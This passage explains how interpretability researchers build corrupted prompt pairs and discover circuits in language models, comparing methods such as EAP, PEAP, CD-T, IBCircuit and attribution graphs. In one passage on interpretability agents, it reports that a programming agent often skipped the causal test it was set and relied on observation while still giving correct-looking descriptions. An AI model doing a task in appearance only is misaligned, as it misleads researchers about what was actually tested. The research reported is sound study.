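| Entity swap | Anna flew from Paris to Rome. She landed in | Anna flew from Paris to Madrid. She landed in | "Rome" becomes "Madrid" |
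| Token swap | The film was great. This review is | The film was awful. This review is | "positive" becomes "negative" |
| Role swap | The dog chased the cat. The one running away was the | The cat chased the dog. The one running away was the | "cat" becomes "dog" |
| Paraphrase | Anna flew from Paris to Rome. She landed in | Anna took a plane from Paris to Rome. She landed in | Still "Rome" |
| Distractor | Anna flew from Paris to Rome. She landed in | Anna flew from Paris to Rome. The sky was grey. She landed in | Still "Rome" |

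For an entity swap, the software finds the names in a prompt, labels each as a person, a place and so on, and replaces one with another of the same type. A token swap replaces a content word with a single-token word of the same part of speech. A role swap uses a grammatical parser to exchange subject and object. Seth and colleagues intend these three rules for making corrupted prompts and their other two for testing a finished circuit.

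The rules work on the form of a sentence, so they can miss what determines the answer. Replacing "Rome" with "Madrid" changes where Anna landed, but replacing "Paris" with "Madrid" does not. Replacing "superb" with "awful" makes the review negative, but replacing it with "great", which is also an adjective, leaves the review positive. A rule can also change "France" to "Italy" in "The capital of France is", but this does not supply the new answer, which has to come from another source.

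This is easier when a program can calculate the answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", which is true. Changing "or" to "and" makes the expression false, while changing "and" to "or" leaves it true. The study picks at random from the single changes that reverse the result, so every corrupted prompt has the opposite answer.

### Why the answer has to change

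If a researcher uses the paraphrase about Anna as the corrupted prompt, the right answer to both prompts is "Rome". If the metric is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer, it subtracts the logit of "Rome" from itself. The result is zero whatever the activations are, so the gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

Choosing "Paris" as the competing answer removes the zero but doesn't make the pair useful. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 on the original and 3.9 on the paraphrase. Replacing every activation at once would change the difference by only 0.1. Individual edges could still have larger effects that mostly cancel, such as 0.8 and −0.7, but these would come from the change in wording. A component that carries "Rome" to the end of the sentence has about the same output on both prompts, so its score is close to zero.

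CircuitKIT checks for pairs like this and logs a warning, or stops with an error on its stricter path. Distractors also change the prompt's length, so the alignment filter removes them before attribution starts.

Answer-preserving edits can be used to test a circuit after it has been found. If the circuit scores 2.0 on the original prompts and 1.9 on paraphrases, a drop of 5%, it probably doesn't depend much on the exact wording. Seth and colleagues ran this test on the refusal circuit they had found from a table of requests. Its score did not change under paraphrase and fell by 5% under role swap. However, they do not say how many prompts each rule altered, and a paraphrase rule that altered none would also leave the score unchanged.

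### Checking each pair

The simplest check compares token counts, but equal counts do not guarantee alignment. A role swap turns "The old dog chased the cat" into "The cat chased the old dog". Both have six words, but "chased" moves from fourth place to third. Small edits can also change the count. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged input, patches only prompts with replaced or misspelled words, because its deletions and distractors change the length. Even among these prompts, it has to drop examples whose two versions have different token counts.

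Another check is whether each answer is a single token. Researchers can sometimes relax this requirement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does by adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the right answer. Li and colleagues kept a model's replies predictable by listing the same answer options, such as France, Spain and Italy, in both prompts and telling the model to respond with one of them.

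A label-consistency check tests whether an edit changed or preserved the prompt's correct answer as intended. It should reject "superb" as a corruption of "great", because the answer stays the same, and a paraphrase that changes which city Anna goes to, because the answer doesn't. The check is only as reliable as its source for the new answer, which might be a program, a table of facts or another model.

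Software measures semantic shift by converting each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and calculating the distance between the two vectors. This can catch an edit that has turned the prompt into nonsense or changed its subject, but it is less useful for identifying which part of the meaning changed. Replacing "Paris" and replacing "Rome" might move the vector by similar amounts, though only one of these edits changes where Anna landed.

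The most direct check is to run the model under study on both prompts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count letters, makes corrupted prompts by changing the word, the letter to count, or both. The answer can stay the same after such a change, as when "cherry" becomes "carrot" and both contain two r's. The study therefore scores both runs by the clean prompt's answer and keeps a pair only if the clean score is above zero, which means the model gets the clean prompt right, and exceeds the corrupted score by more than 0.5.

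CircuitKIT does not apply all of these checks to edited prompts automatically. To check label consistency and semantic shift, a user has to set up a chain of validators, which can also report the average effect of the edits on the model. Even a pair that passes every check may differ in more than one relevant attribute, as France and Japan do.

### Prompts that the rules cannot edit

Seth and colleagues acknowledge that their rules rely on a recognisable grammatical structure and may have nothing to change in instructions or safety-related prompts. "Summarise this article in two sentences" contains no names to swap, and its verb has no stated subject to exchange with the object. A token swap could replace "article" with "essay", but the model's task would not change.

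Requests that a model should refuse raise a similar difficulty. Replacing "explain" with "describe" in a harmful request produces a well-formed request that the model should still refuse. To make the request harmless, the software has to find the words that make it harmful, and part-of-speech labels do not identify those words. Seth and colleagues recommend that users supply their own corrupted prompts in such cases.

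They also leave open whether automatically edited pairs carry a useful signal on three datasets: AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions; TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions; and StereoSet, which measures stereotypes. Their refusal experiment does not settle this because its table already contained both halves of each pair.

### Matching parts of prompts instead of positions

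Language models can help with existing prompts of different lengths by dividing them into corresponding parts. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) used a model this way in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* because they wanted to score edges separately at each position. EAP normally adds up an edge's scores over the whole prompt, so an edge that scores 5 at one word and −5 at another gets a total of zero. An edge that scores 0.2 at each of 30 positions gets 6 and outranks one that scores 5 at a single important word.

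These problems are common in practice. On IOI in GPT-2 small, preventing cancellation changed 17% of the top 1% of edges. When Haklay and colleagues kept the scoring the same and used different samples of prompts, about 4% changed. Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each position separately and includes the connections through which a head reads from earlier positions. On the greater-than task, where every prompt has the same layout, PEAP's circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits and were as faithful.

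For less uniform datasets, Haklay and colleagues match the parts of different prompts with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" could be the subject span. "Black Plague" could fill the same span in another prompt, although it has more tokens. The procedure works as follows:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes a schema for each of three samples of prompts and merges them into one. The spans must cover every token and come in the same order in every prompt.
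2. If the schema fits fewer than 80% of the sampled prompts, the process starts again.
3. The model assigns every token in the dataset to a span. Prompts with an invalid assignment are left out, and the run counts as a success only if at least 90% are valid.
4. PEAP adds up each edge's scores within the spans, averages them over the prompts and builds a circuit from the results.
5. To test the circuit on a prompt, the software converts the spans back into that prompt's tokens.

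Three full runs were usually enough for at least one success. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B did not meet the validity requirements.

The schemas improved when Claude also saw which tokens most affected the output of the model under study. Without this information, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in the greater-than prompts into one span, but with it, Claude separated the last two digits, as the human-written schema did. The model has to compare those two digits with its answer.

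Haklay and colleagues measured a circuit's faithfulness by how often it predicted the same next token as the full model. They tested the greater-than and IOI tasks in GPT-2 small, and IOI and a gender-bias task in Llama-3-8B. With the extra information, circuits from Claude's schemas were about as faithful as circuits from human-written schemas. On IOI in Llama-3-8B, the circuits from Claude's schemas were slightly more faithful, possibly because people had designed the human schema for GPT-2 small.

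Claude only labelled existing prompts, although Seth and colleagues describe this work as generating templates. The researchers still chose the corruptions, such as three unrelated names for IOI. For the gender-bias test, several corruptions were plausible and each would have favoured different components, so they ablated with averages over four kinds of prompt. A schema lets positions differ between examples, but PEAP still compares the two halves of a pair at the same positions.

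Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) dropped that requirement too in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They compared prompts about ethical disputes with versions that also suggested the author was in the wrong. For each pair, they kept the model's written response fixed and recorded how the suggestion changed the predicted probabilities at every token. They then trained a small network to edit the model's activations on one prompt so that the model's predictions matched those on the other. Only the predictions have to correspond, so the prompts can differ by an insertion, a deletion or a paraphrase.

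In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, these edits closed 47.8% of the gap between the two sets of predictions, compared with 20.4% when the network was trained to reproduce the other prompt's activations. Many of the most important edits fell on the question and on spaces, line breaks or punctuation. Because the trained network is not part of the original model, Im and colleagues treated these locations as hypotheses and tested them with ordinary activation patching. Patching there shifted the model's predictions towards those for the other prompt.

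### How reliably language models change an answer

A language model can also write the corrupted prompt. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make small edits that reverse their own judgements. Each model labelled a text, rewrote it to get the opposite label, and then labelled the new version. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences in which one may or may not follow from the other. The table shows how often the label changed with the basic instructions for six of the ten models.

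| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama, 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama, 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen, 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen, 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across all settings, each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the success rate. The largest models still failed on 6–18% of texts. These are Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, and newer ones probably do better. But even a 6% failure rate would leave 600 bad pairs in an untested set of 10,000.

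The test has to take place in a new conversation, because a model's earlier prediction can bias its new one if both are in the same context (*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, 2025). In circuit research, the edit also has to change the answer of the model under study, which may not be the model that wrote the edit. An edit that changes a large commercial model's answer may not change GPT-2 small's.

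A successful edit may also be unsuitable for patching. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a model turns "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The sentiment changes, but the sentence shrinks from eleven words to eight. When instructed to list the decisive words first and change only those, the model keeps the original ending except for replacing "failed" with "managed". This version still has eleven words, so it is more likely to align with the original.

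Listing the decisive words first gave the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but it did not consistently make the edits more likely to change the label. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on film reviews, the success rate fell from 92% to 82%.

*iFlip* (2026) tries to make successful edits smaller. It gives the language model a classifier's label and confidence for the new text, then prompts it for a version closer to the original that keeps the new label. A circuit researcher could use the model under study as the classifier and add token counts to the feedback, so that the loop would work towards several of the requirements for a pair at once.

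### Starting from facts

Asking a model to change a stated fact gives it a clearer task than asking it to change a label. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) used GPT-4o to write false answers to questions and then passages supporting those answers. It discarded refusals and replies in the wrong format. It then showed GPT-4o the remaining examples in a new conversation and kept only those for which the model chose the intended answer.

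This produced 29,000 examples for $77.83, or about a quarter of a cent each. Kaushik and colleagues had paid crowd workers 65 cents for each revised text. But the 29,000 examples were for training, so their price does not include matching token counts or testing the edits on a model under study.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies stricter rules to chains of facts. Suppose a prompt states that Ana's teacher is Ben, that Ben lives in Lima and that Carl lives in Quito, then asks where Ana's teacher lives. Changing the teacher to Carl changes the answer from Lima to Quito, which can be worked out because the prompt already states where Carl lives. The study makes one such edit for every step in a chain. All 1,000 examples passed a validator that derives the original and edited answers again from the finished text. The study uses only clean runs in which the model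 answers correctly and in exactly the required format.

The validator confirms only that the text supports the new answer, so a researcher still needs to measure whether the model under study gives that answer.

### Agents that write their own experiments

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 more control. For each of six known circuits, the agent received 20 prompts and a list of components, and had to explain what each component does. It could inspect attention patterns and write its own prompt pairs for activation patching. It averaged 14 tool calls per component.

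Some of its prompts differed a lot from the usual templates. For IOI, it used "Mark wrote and James read the letter, Mark then handed it to" to test how a head behaves when both people do something. It also replaced the two people with a company and a client.

These experiments did not clearly improve the final explanations. Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results based on ten randomly chosen corrupted prompts and explained each component in one pass. The two systems matched the published explanations about equally well. This result is weak evidence about the quality of the agent's pairs, because the comparison scored only the final explanations, and Claude may have known some of them in advance. When asked, Claude could list the heads in the IOI circuit and their functions without running an experiment.

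To find out how much the systems relied on this knowledge, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy on IOI fell substantially only when shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix. Claude was therefore using the experimental results, but may have filled gaps in them from memory.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using 84 small transformers with known circuits and leaving out IOI. The agent in this paper forms a hypothesis about a component, then plans and programs an intervention to test it. If a component seems to detect the letter "x", a good plan is to replace its activations on "x" with those from other letters, do the reverse, and check whether the output changes as expected.

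People rated the plans from 0 to 2 according to whether they would test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 had the highest average rating, 1.71, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a 93% success rate but a lower average rating, 1.24. Some plans tested only part of a hypothesis. For example, one agent proposed that a component combines information from earlier words, but its experiment did not check for that.

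Agents sometimes skipped the causal test when no procedure required it. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, on 31 of the tasks, and it intervened on the model in only 15. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. It still described the overall task correctly as often as the structured agent did, so a correct description is poor evidence that an agent ran a causal test.

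In both studies, the agents started from a known circuit. Neither study tests whether agent-written pairs would lead a discovery algorithm to the right components.

### Whose assumptions go into the pairs

Automatic editing keeps the assumptions that go into a hand-written pair. Someone who chooses an entity-swap rule assumes that names determine the answer, just as someone who replaces names by hand does. The software applies the rule more consistently, but it also repeats any mistake in every pair.

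A language model makes these choices anew for each prompt, but its choices may resemble a person's. Kalyvas and colleagues compared the words their models changed with words that people had marked as evidence for the label. Larger models changed the marked words more often. Asking a model to name the decisive words first usually increased the overlap, but did not reliably make the edits more effective. A pair can therefore look sensible to a person while changing something that matters little to the model under study. Information from that model can correct this, as it did when Claude separated the digits of the starting year.

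The generator's style may also matter, since the circuits that Wu and colleagues found depended strongly on wording. If a language model writes 10,000 pairs in a few sentence patterns, the pairs may be less varied than their number suggests. However, when Pomerants and colleagues exchanged circuits between their four automatic corruptions of proteins, the circuits' performance changed little.

The same exchange of circuits would work for pairs written by language models. A researcher could have two different models write pairs for one behaviour, find a circuit from each set, and test each circuit on the other set and on a few dozen pairs written by a person. If both circuits remain faithful in every test, the models' writing habits probably had little effect on the result. All three sets could still leave out the same cases, because the models learned to write from human text.

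## Finding circuits without a corrupted prompt

Some behaviours have no obvious corrupted prompt, so several methods for finding circuits use only clean prompts. Testing whether a component matters still requires a baseline to compare its activation with. This baseline can be zero, an average, random noise or a blank response, and the choice affects which components end up in the circuit.

### Zeros and averages

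Suppose an attention head outputs 7 on sentences where a name occurs twice and 5 on all others. Ablating the head on an IOI sentence changes its output by an amount that depends on the replacement value.

| Replacement | Value | Change in the head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 7 |
| Average over ordinary IOI sentences | 7 | 0 |
| Average over sentences with three unrelated names | 5 | 2 |
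| Output on one corrupted prompt with three unrelated names | 5 | 2 |

Zero ablation removes everything the head does, including what it contributes to every sentence. Replacing the head's output with its average over IOI sentences removes nothing, because those sentences all repeat a name. Only the last two replacements isolate the response to the repetition, and both require sentences without a repeated name. Mean ablation therefore doesn't require a partner for each prompt, but the researcher still has to decide what the reference prompts should leave out.

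A corrupted prompt can supply a lot of this shared processing. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI and greater-than in six models, keeping about 70% of the components in each circuit. When the remaining components took their activations from the corrupted prompt, every circuit recovered at least 91% of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts. When those activations were set to zero instead, recovery ranged from 24% to 100%. The lowest recovery was for the IOI circuit in Gemma-2-2B, which had recovered the whole gap with corrupted activations.

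### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita avoid ablation altogether. At each point in the residual stream, the model adds several vectors together, and their method scores each one by how close it is to the sum. If y is the sum and z is one of the vectors, then:

proximity of z = ‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, or 0 if this is negative

importance of z = proximity of z / total proximity of all the vectors

Here ‖y‖ is the size of y, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. Suppose three vectors add up to (4, 2), which has size 6.

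| Vector | Distance from the sum | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The implicit baseline is the zero vector, which is 6 away from the sum. A vector scores above 0 only if it is closer to the sum than that. The third vector scores 0 because it points the other way, although removing it would change the sum.

The search starts from the final vector at the last token and keeps the inputs whose importance is above a threshold. It repeats this at each point those inputs came from until it reaches the prompt. It divides each head's output among the tokens the head attended to, taking the attention weights as given. A single forward pass provides all the numbers. On 50 IOI prompts, the search took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

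The formula doesn't refer to "Mary" or "John", so a head that does the same job in every sentence can score as highly as one that selects the name. In GPT-2 small, the routes for IOI contained most of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found, and several others that appeared on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita then ran the method on sentences with three unrelated names and subtracted how often each head appeared there from how often it appeared on IOI prompts. This removed the additional heads. It also removed the heads that pass on information about the previous token, which belong to the known circuit but matter equally in both kinds of sentence.

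Ferrando and Voita say their method has an advantage over patching because it can list both the heads that matter overall and those that matter more for IOI. The second list still requires contrastive sentences, but they don't have to align with the originals, because the method only compares how often each head appears.

We can use the first list for questions that have no natural prompt pair, such as which heads matter in general. To find these heads, Ferrando and Voita ran the method on Llama 2 7B with 1,000 web sentences. The important heads included ones that attend to the previous token and ones that join the pieces of a split word. Other components were active mainly on code or on text in other languages.

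### Splitting activations into two parts

Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) follows one component's contribution through the rest of the model. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, split a head's output into a relevant part, β, and an irrelevant part, γ:

β = output − average output

γ = average output

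Fixed rules then carry both parts through each later component so that the parts always add up to the real activation. In a linear layer, for example, the weights multiply each part separately, and the parts share the layer's constant term in proportion to their sizes.

If the head in the earlier example has an output of 7 and an average of 5, β is 2 and γ is 5. Suppose a later component doubles its input and adds 7. Doubling makes β 4 and γ 10. Of the added 7, 2 goes to β and 5 to γ, making them 6 and 15, which sum to the component's real output of 21. The head's relevance to that component is the size of β divided by the size of γ, or 6 / 15 = 0.4.

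The algorithm first finds the heads most relevant to the model's answer. It then finds the heads most relevant to those, and continues back through the model, dropping heads whose removal improves the circuit's performance. Because relevance depends on the size of a head's effect and not its direction, the method also finds heads that lower the score of the right answer, such as the negative name movers in IOI.

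CD-T does not need a corrupted version of each prompt, but Hsu and colleagues still introduced a contrast through their choice of prompts to average over. For IOI they used sentences with three unrelated names, and for docstring completion they used functions with random argument names. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, the example head would have had a β of 0 and would not have appeared in the results.

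With these averages, CD-T ranked a head from the known circuit above a head outside it about 97% of the time across IOI, greater-than and docstring completion. It took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. The scores cover only attention heads, which matters when comparing these results with later ones.

### Learning which components to keep

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, train a mask over the whole model at once. Each component gets an adjustable weight λ between 0 and 1, which controls how much of its activation gets through:

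new activation = λ × original activation + (1 − λ) × noise

The noise has the same mean and variance as that component's activations across the batch of prompts. This keeps it closer to the model's normal range than the noise in ROME. Training then minimises:

KL divergence from the full model's predictions + penalty × information that gets through

The first term favours weights that preserve the model's output, and the second favours replacing as much as possible with noise. The components with the highest weights form the circuit. The target is the full model's predictions, so the method doesn't need a corrupted prompt or a competing answer.

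Its baseline is close to an average over the batch, so it can miss heads that matter if every prompt has the same form. The example head outputs about 7 on every IOI sentence, so the noise that replaces that output is also about 7. Training could then lower the head's weight to zero with little effect on the predictions, even though the head detects the repeated name. Mixing in other kinds of sentence would make the head's output vary, and the noise would then remove the information about the repeated name.

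Seth and colleagues tried IBCircuit on the table of requests they had used to study refusal. They had no pairs to align, so they kept all 334 rows instead of 265. The circuit contained 70% of the model's neurons and gave the right answer an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the full model. But the clean prompts were the harmful requests, for which the right answer is always "No", so a circuit that answered "No" to everything would have done equally well. Testing on harmless requests would reveal such a circuit, but those are the corrupted prompts that the method had left out.

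### Open-ended responses

Most pairs end just before a one-token answer, which rules out tasks such as summarising an article. Sun proposes clean-to-clean patching for longer responses:

1. Let the model write a response to the prompt.
2. Replace the response with padding tokens, so that the blank version is as long as the original, and save the model's activations.
3. Run the model on the text with the response, and patch in activations from the blank version.
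4. At each token of the response, measure how far the patch moves the model's prediction, and add up the results.

The score for a response of n tokens is:

score = KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₙ

Each term is the KL divergence between the normal and patched predictions for one token, given the original tokens before it. A stricter score would compare the probabilities of entire responses, but this requires averaging over everything the model might have written.

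The baseline is a blank response, in which the model has written nothing so far. For the instruction "Summarise this article in two sentences", the method could therefore find components that help write the summary, including those that handle grammar, track the article's subject and determine when the text ends. The blank response removes all of this at once, so the scores can't distinguish the components that limit the summary to two sentences from the rest.

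Sun applied the method to questions about whether sports statements are plausible, using Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. He randomly divided the questions into five groups and compared the groups' edge rankings. The rankings agreed more closely when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Sun suggests that step-by-step reasoning leads a model to reuse the same components. The rankings may also have been more alike because longer responses share more ordinary writing, even if the reasoning varied.

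### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains a model's output on a single prompt by analysing a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP layers. The transcoder is a network that learns to approximate the output of these layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas. Error nodes add the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP layers' output.

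The replacement model keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors that the original model had on the prompt. With these fixed, the effect of one feature on another is linear:

direct effect = activation of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", its direct effect on that feature is 2. An inactive feature has no effect, so the baseline is again zero. The software library *circuit-tracer*, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit-Tracer*, calculates these effects between all active features, error nodes, input tokens and output logits to produce an attribution graph.

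Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that such graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output. Some of the influence passes through error nodes, which have no interpretation. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Birardi made graphs for five short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B. On average, features carried 70% of the influence from the prompt to the answer.

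Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out why each head attended where it did. This would be a serious omission for IOI, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. Information flow routes have the same limitation, whereas ACC++ traces the signals that direct a head's attention.

*Query Circuits* (2025) finds a separate circuit for each prompt, but it still makes a corrupted version of the prompt first for contrast. For IOI, it replaces the repeated name with a third name, and for arithmetic, it uses a different sum with the same number of operands.

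### Six algorithms on the same task

Seth and colleagues ran six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small, where the main attention heads are already known. Four of the algorithms need corrupted prompts. One of these is EAP-GP, a variant of EAP-IG that follows a curved path between the clean and corrupted prompts instead of a straight one. The other two algorithms, IBCircuit and CD-T, use only clean prompts.

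The table shows each circuit's faithfulness when activations outside the circuit are corrupted and when they are set to zero. The next column shows how many of 15 known heads rank among the algorithm's top 15 components.

| Algorithm | Faithfulness, corrupted activations | Faithfulness, zeros | Known heads found | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 (60%) | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 (60%) | 87 |
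| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 (67%) | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 (13%) | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 (33%) | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

ACDC's low scores are weak evidence of how well the algorithm works, because Seth and colleagues had to convert its set of edges into a fixed number of components. They also ran each algorithm with only one random seed.

CD-T's circuit is faithful by both measures, but its 15 highest-ranked components include all 12 of the model's MLP layers and none of the known heads. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the known heads do a specific job: they track which name repeats and copy the other. Contrastive methods subtract the work that both prompts require, such as recognising names, while a method that uses only clean prompts can give high scores to the components that do that work.

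The results of the two faithfulness tests fit this explanation. All four contrastive methods did better when the test used corrupted activations than when it used zeros, and both clean-only methods did better with zeros. Corrupted activations supply whatever the two prompts share, so a circuit can do well without any of the shared components, while zeros supply none of it. Each kind of method therefore did better on the test that resembled its own baseline.

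CD-T's ranking may have other causes. An MLP layer is much larger than an attention head, and Ferrando and Voita found that their own method tended to score MLP layers higher for this reason. But size doesn't explain why none of the three heads in CD-T's top 15 were among the known ones. Hsu and colleagues had found the known heads with the same method, but they left out the MLP layers and averaged over sentences with unrelated names. Either difference could explain the result.

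The finding that known heads are absent also covers only the top 15 components. The faithfulness scores are for a circuit with about 70% of the model's 156 components, or roughly 109. If that circuit includes all 12 MLP layers, it also includes about 97 of the 144 heads, and a random choice of 97 heads would include about ten of the known ones. The circuit that passed the tests could therefore contain most of the known heads, ranked below the top 15.

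A researcher could test the main explanation by running CD-T on sentences with three unrelated names. If the same 15 components ranked first, they would be part of the model's general processing. If they didn't, at least some would be specific to IOI, and the known circuit would be missing them.

### Contrasts in validation

Researchers who find a circuit without corrupted prompts often still use them to test it. Bian and colleagues tested IBCircuit's circuits by replacing the activations outside them with activations from corrupted IOI and greater-than prompts. In their comparison, Seth and colleagues used the model's score on the corrupted prompts as the bottom of the scale, even in the test that replaced activations with zeros.

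Interpreting an attribution graph also requires other prompts, because a researcher learns what a feature represents by seeing how it responds to them. Birardi reports an estimate that an expert needs about two hours to analyse one graph. In Birardi's automated version, a language model suggests concepts from the original prompt and writes new prompts about each one. The method then groups features that respond in similar ways. These groups carried 54% of the influence from the prompt to the answer, compared with 70% for the full graphs, because the method leaves out many minor features.

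Birardi then replaced Dallas with Oakland in a prompt about state capitals, which changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento. About 64% of the features carried over to the new prompt. These shared features were in layer 6 on average, while features that promote a particular answer were in layer 16 on average and tended to be specific to one prompt. Like a contrastive pair, the substitution separates features that handle any question of this kind from those that depend on the city.

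This comparison shows which features are active, but not whether they cause the answer. To test that, a researcher can use *circuit-tracer* to set features to chosen values. Turning off the Texas features and turning on the California ones should make the model answer "Sacramento". This is a form of activation patching in which the values come from the second prompt. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, these graphs revealed new mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku when combined with suitable prompts and interventions.

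### Which questions need a pair

A researcher who asks why a model answers "Mary" rather than "John" needs a contrast, because the question names the alternative. Claims about what a component represents also need one. If a head is active on a sentence about Dallas, it may respond to Dallas, to any city or to any capitalised word, and only other prompts can distinguish these possibilities. A claim that a circuit is specific to refusal likewise has to be tested on harmless requests, as the IBCircuit experiment showed.

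The contrast doesn't always have to be a matched pair. Saadatinia and colleagues calculated steering directions for toxicity using unrelated text, and these had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. The same substitution failed for sycophancy.

A contrastive pair is less important for finding which components a model relies on in ordinary text, as in the experiment with 1,000 web sentences. It can also be unnecessary for exploring an unexpected answer, because an attribution graph can suggest which features led to the answer before the researcher knows what to change in the prompt.

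Pruning is another case where pairs may be unnecessary, because a smaller model needs general-purpose components as well as task-specific ones. Seth and colleagues removed the 30% of components that each method ranked lowest in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then tested the model on yes-or-no questions. The model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy with IBCircuit, which uses only clean prompts, compared with 92.7% with EAP-GP and 57.1% with EAP-IG, which both use pairs. But it kept only 50.2% with CD-T, which also uses only clean prompts, slightly less than with random removal. The best ranking didn't require pairs, but accuracy depended more on the choice of method than on whether it used them.

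Testing a circuit also takes fewer pairs than discovering one. Discovery can take hundreds of aligned pairs to average out noise in the edge scores. If an attribution graph has already suggested a Texas feature, a researcher can begin to test it with a few substitutions, such as Oakland or Chicago for Dallas, and can choose cities for which the model already answers correctly.
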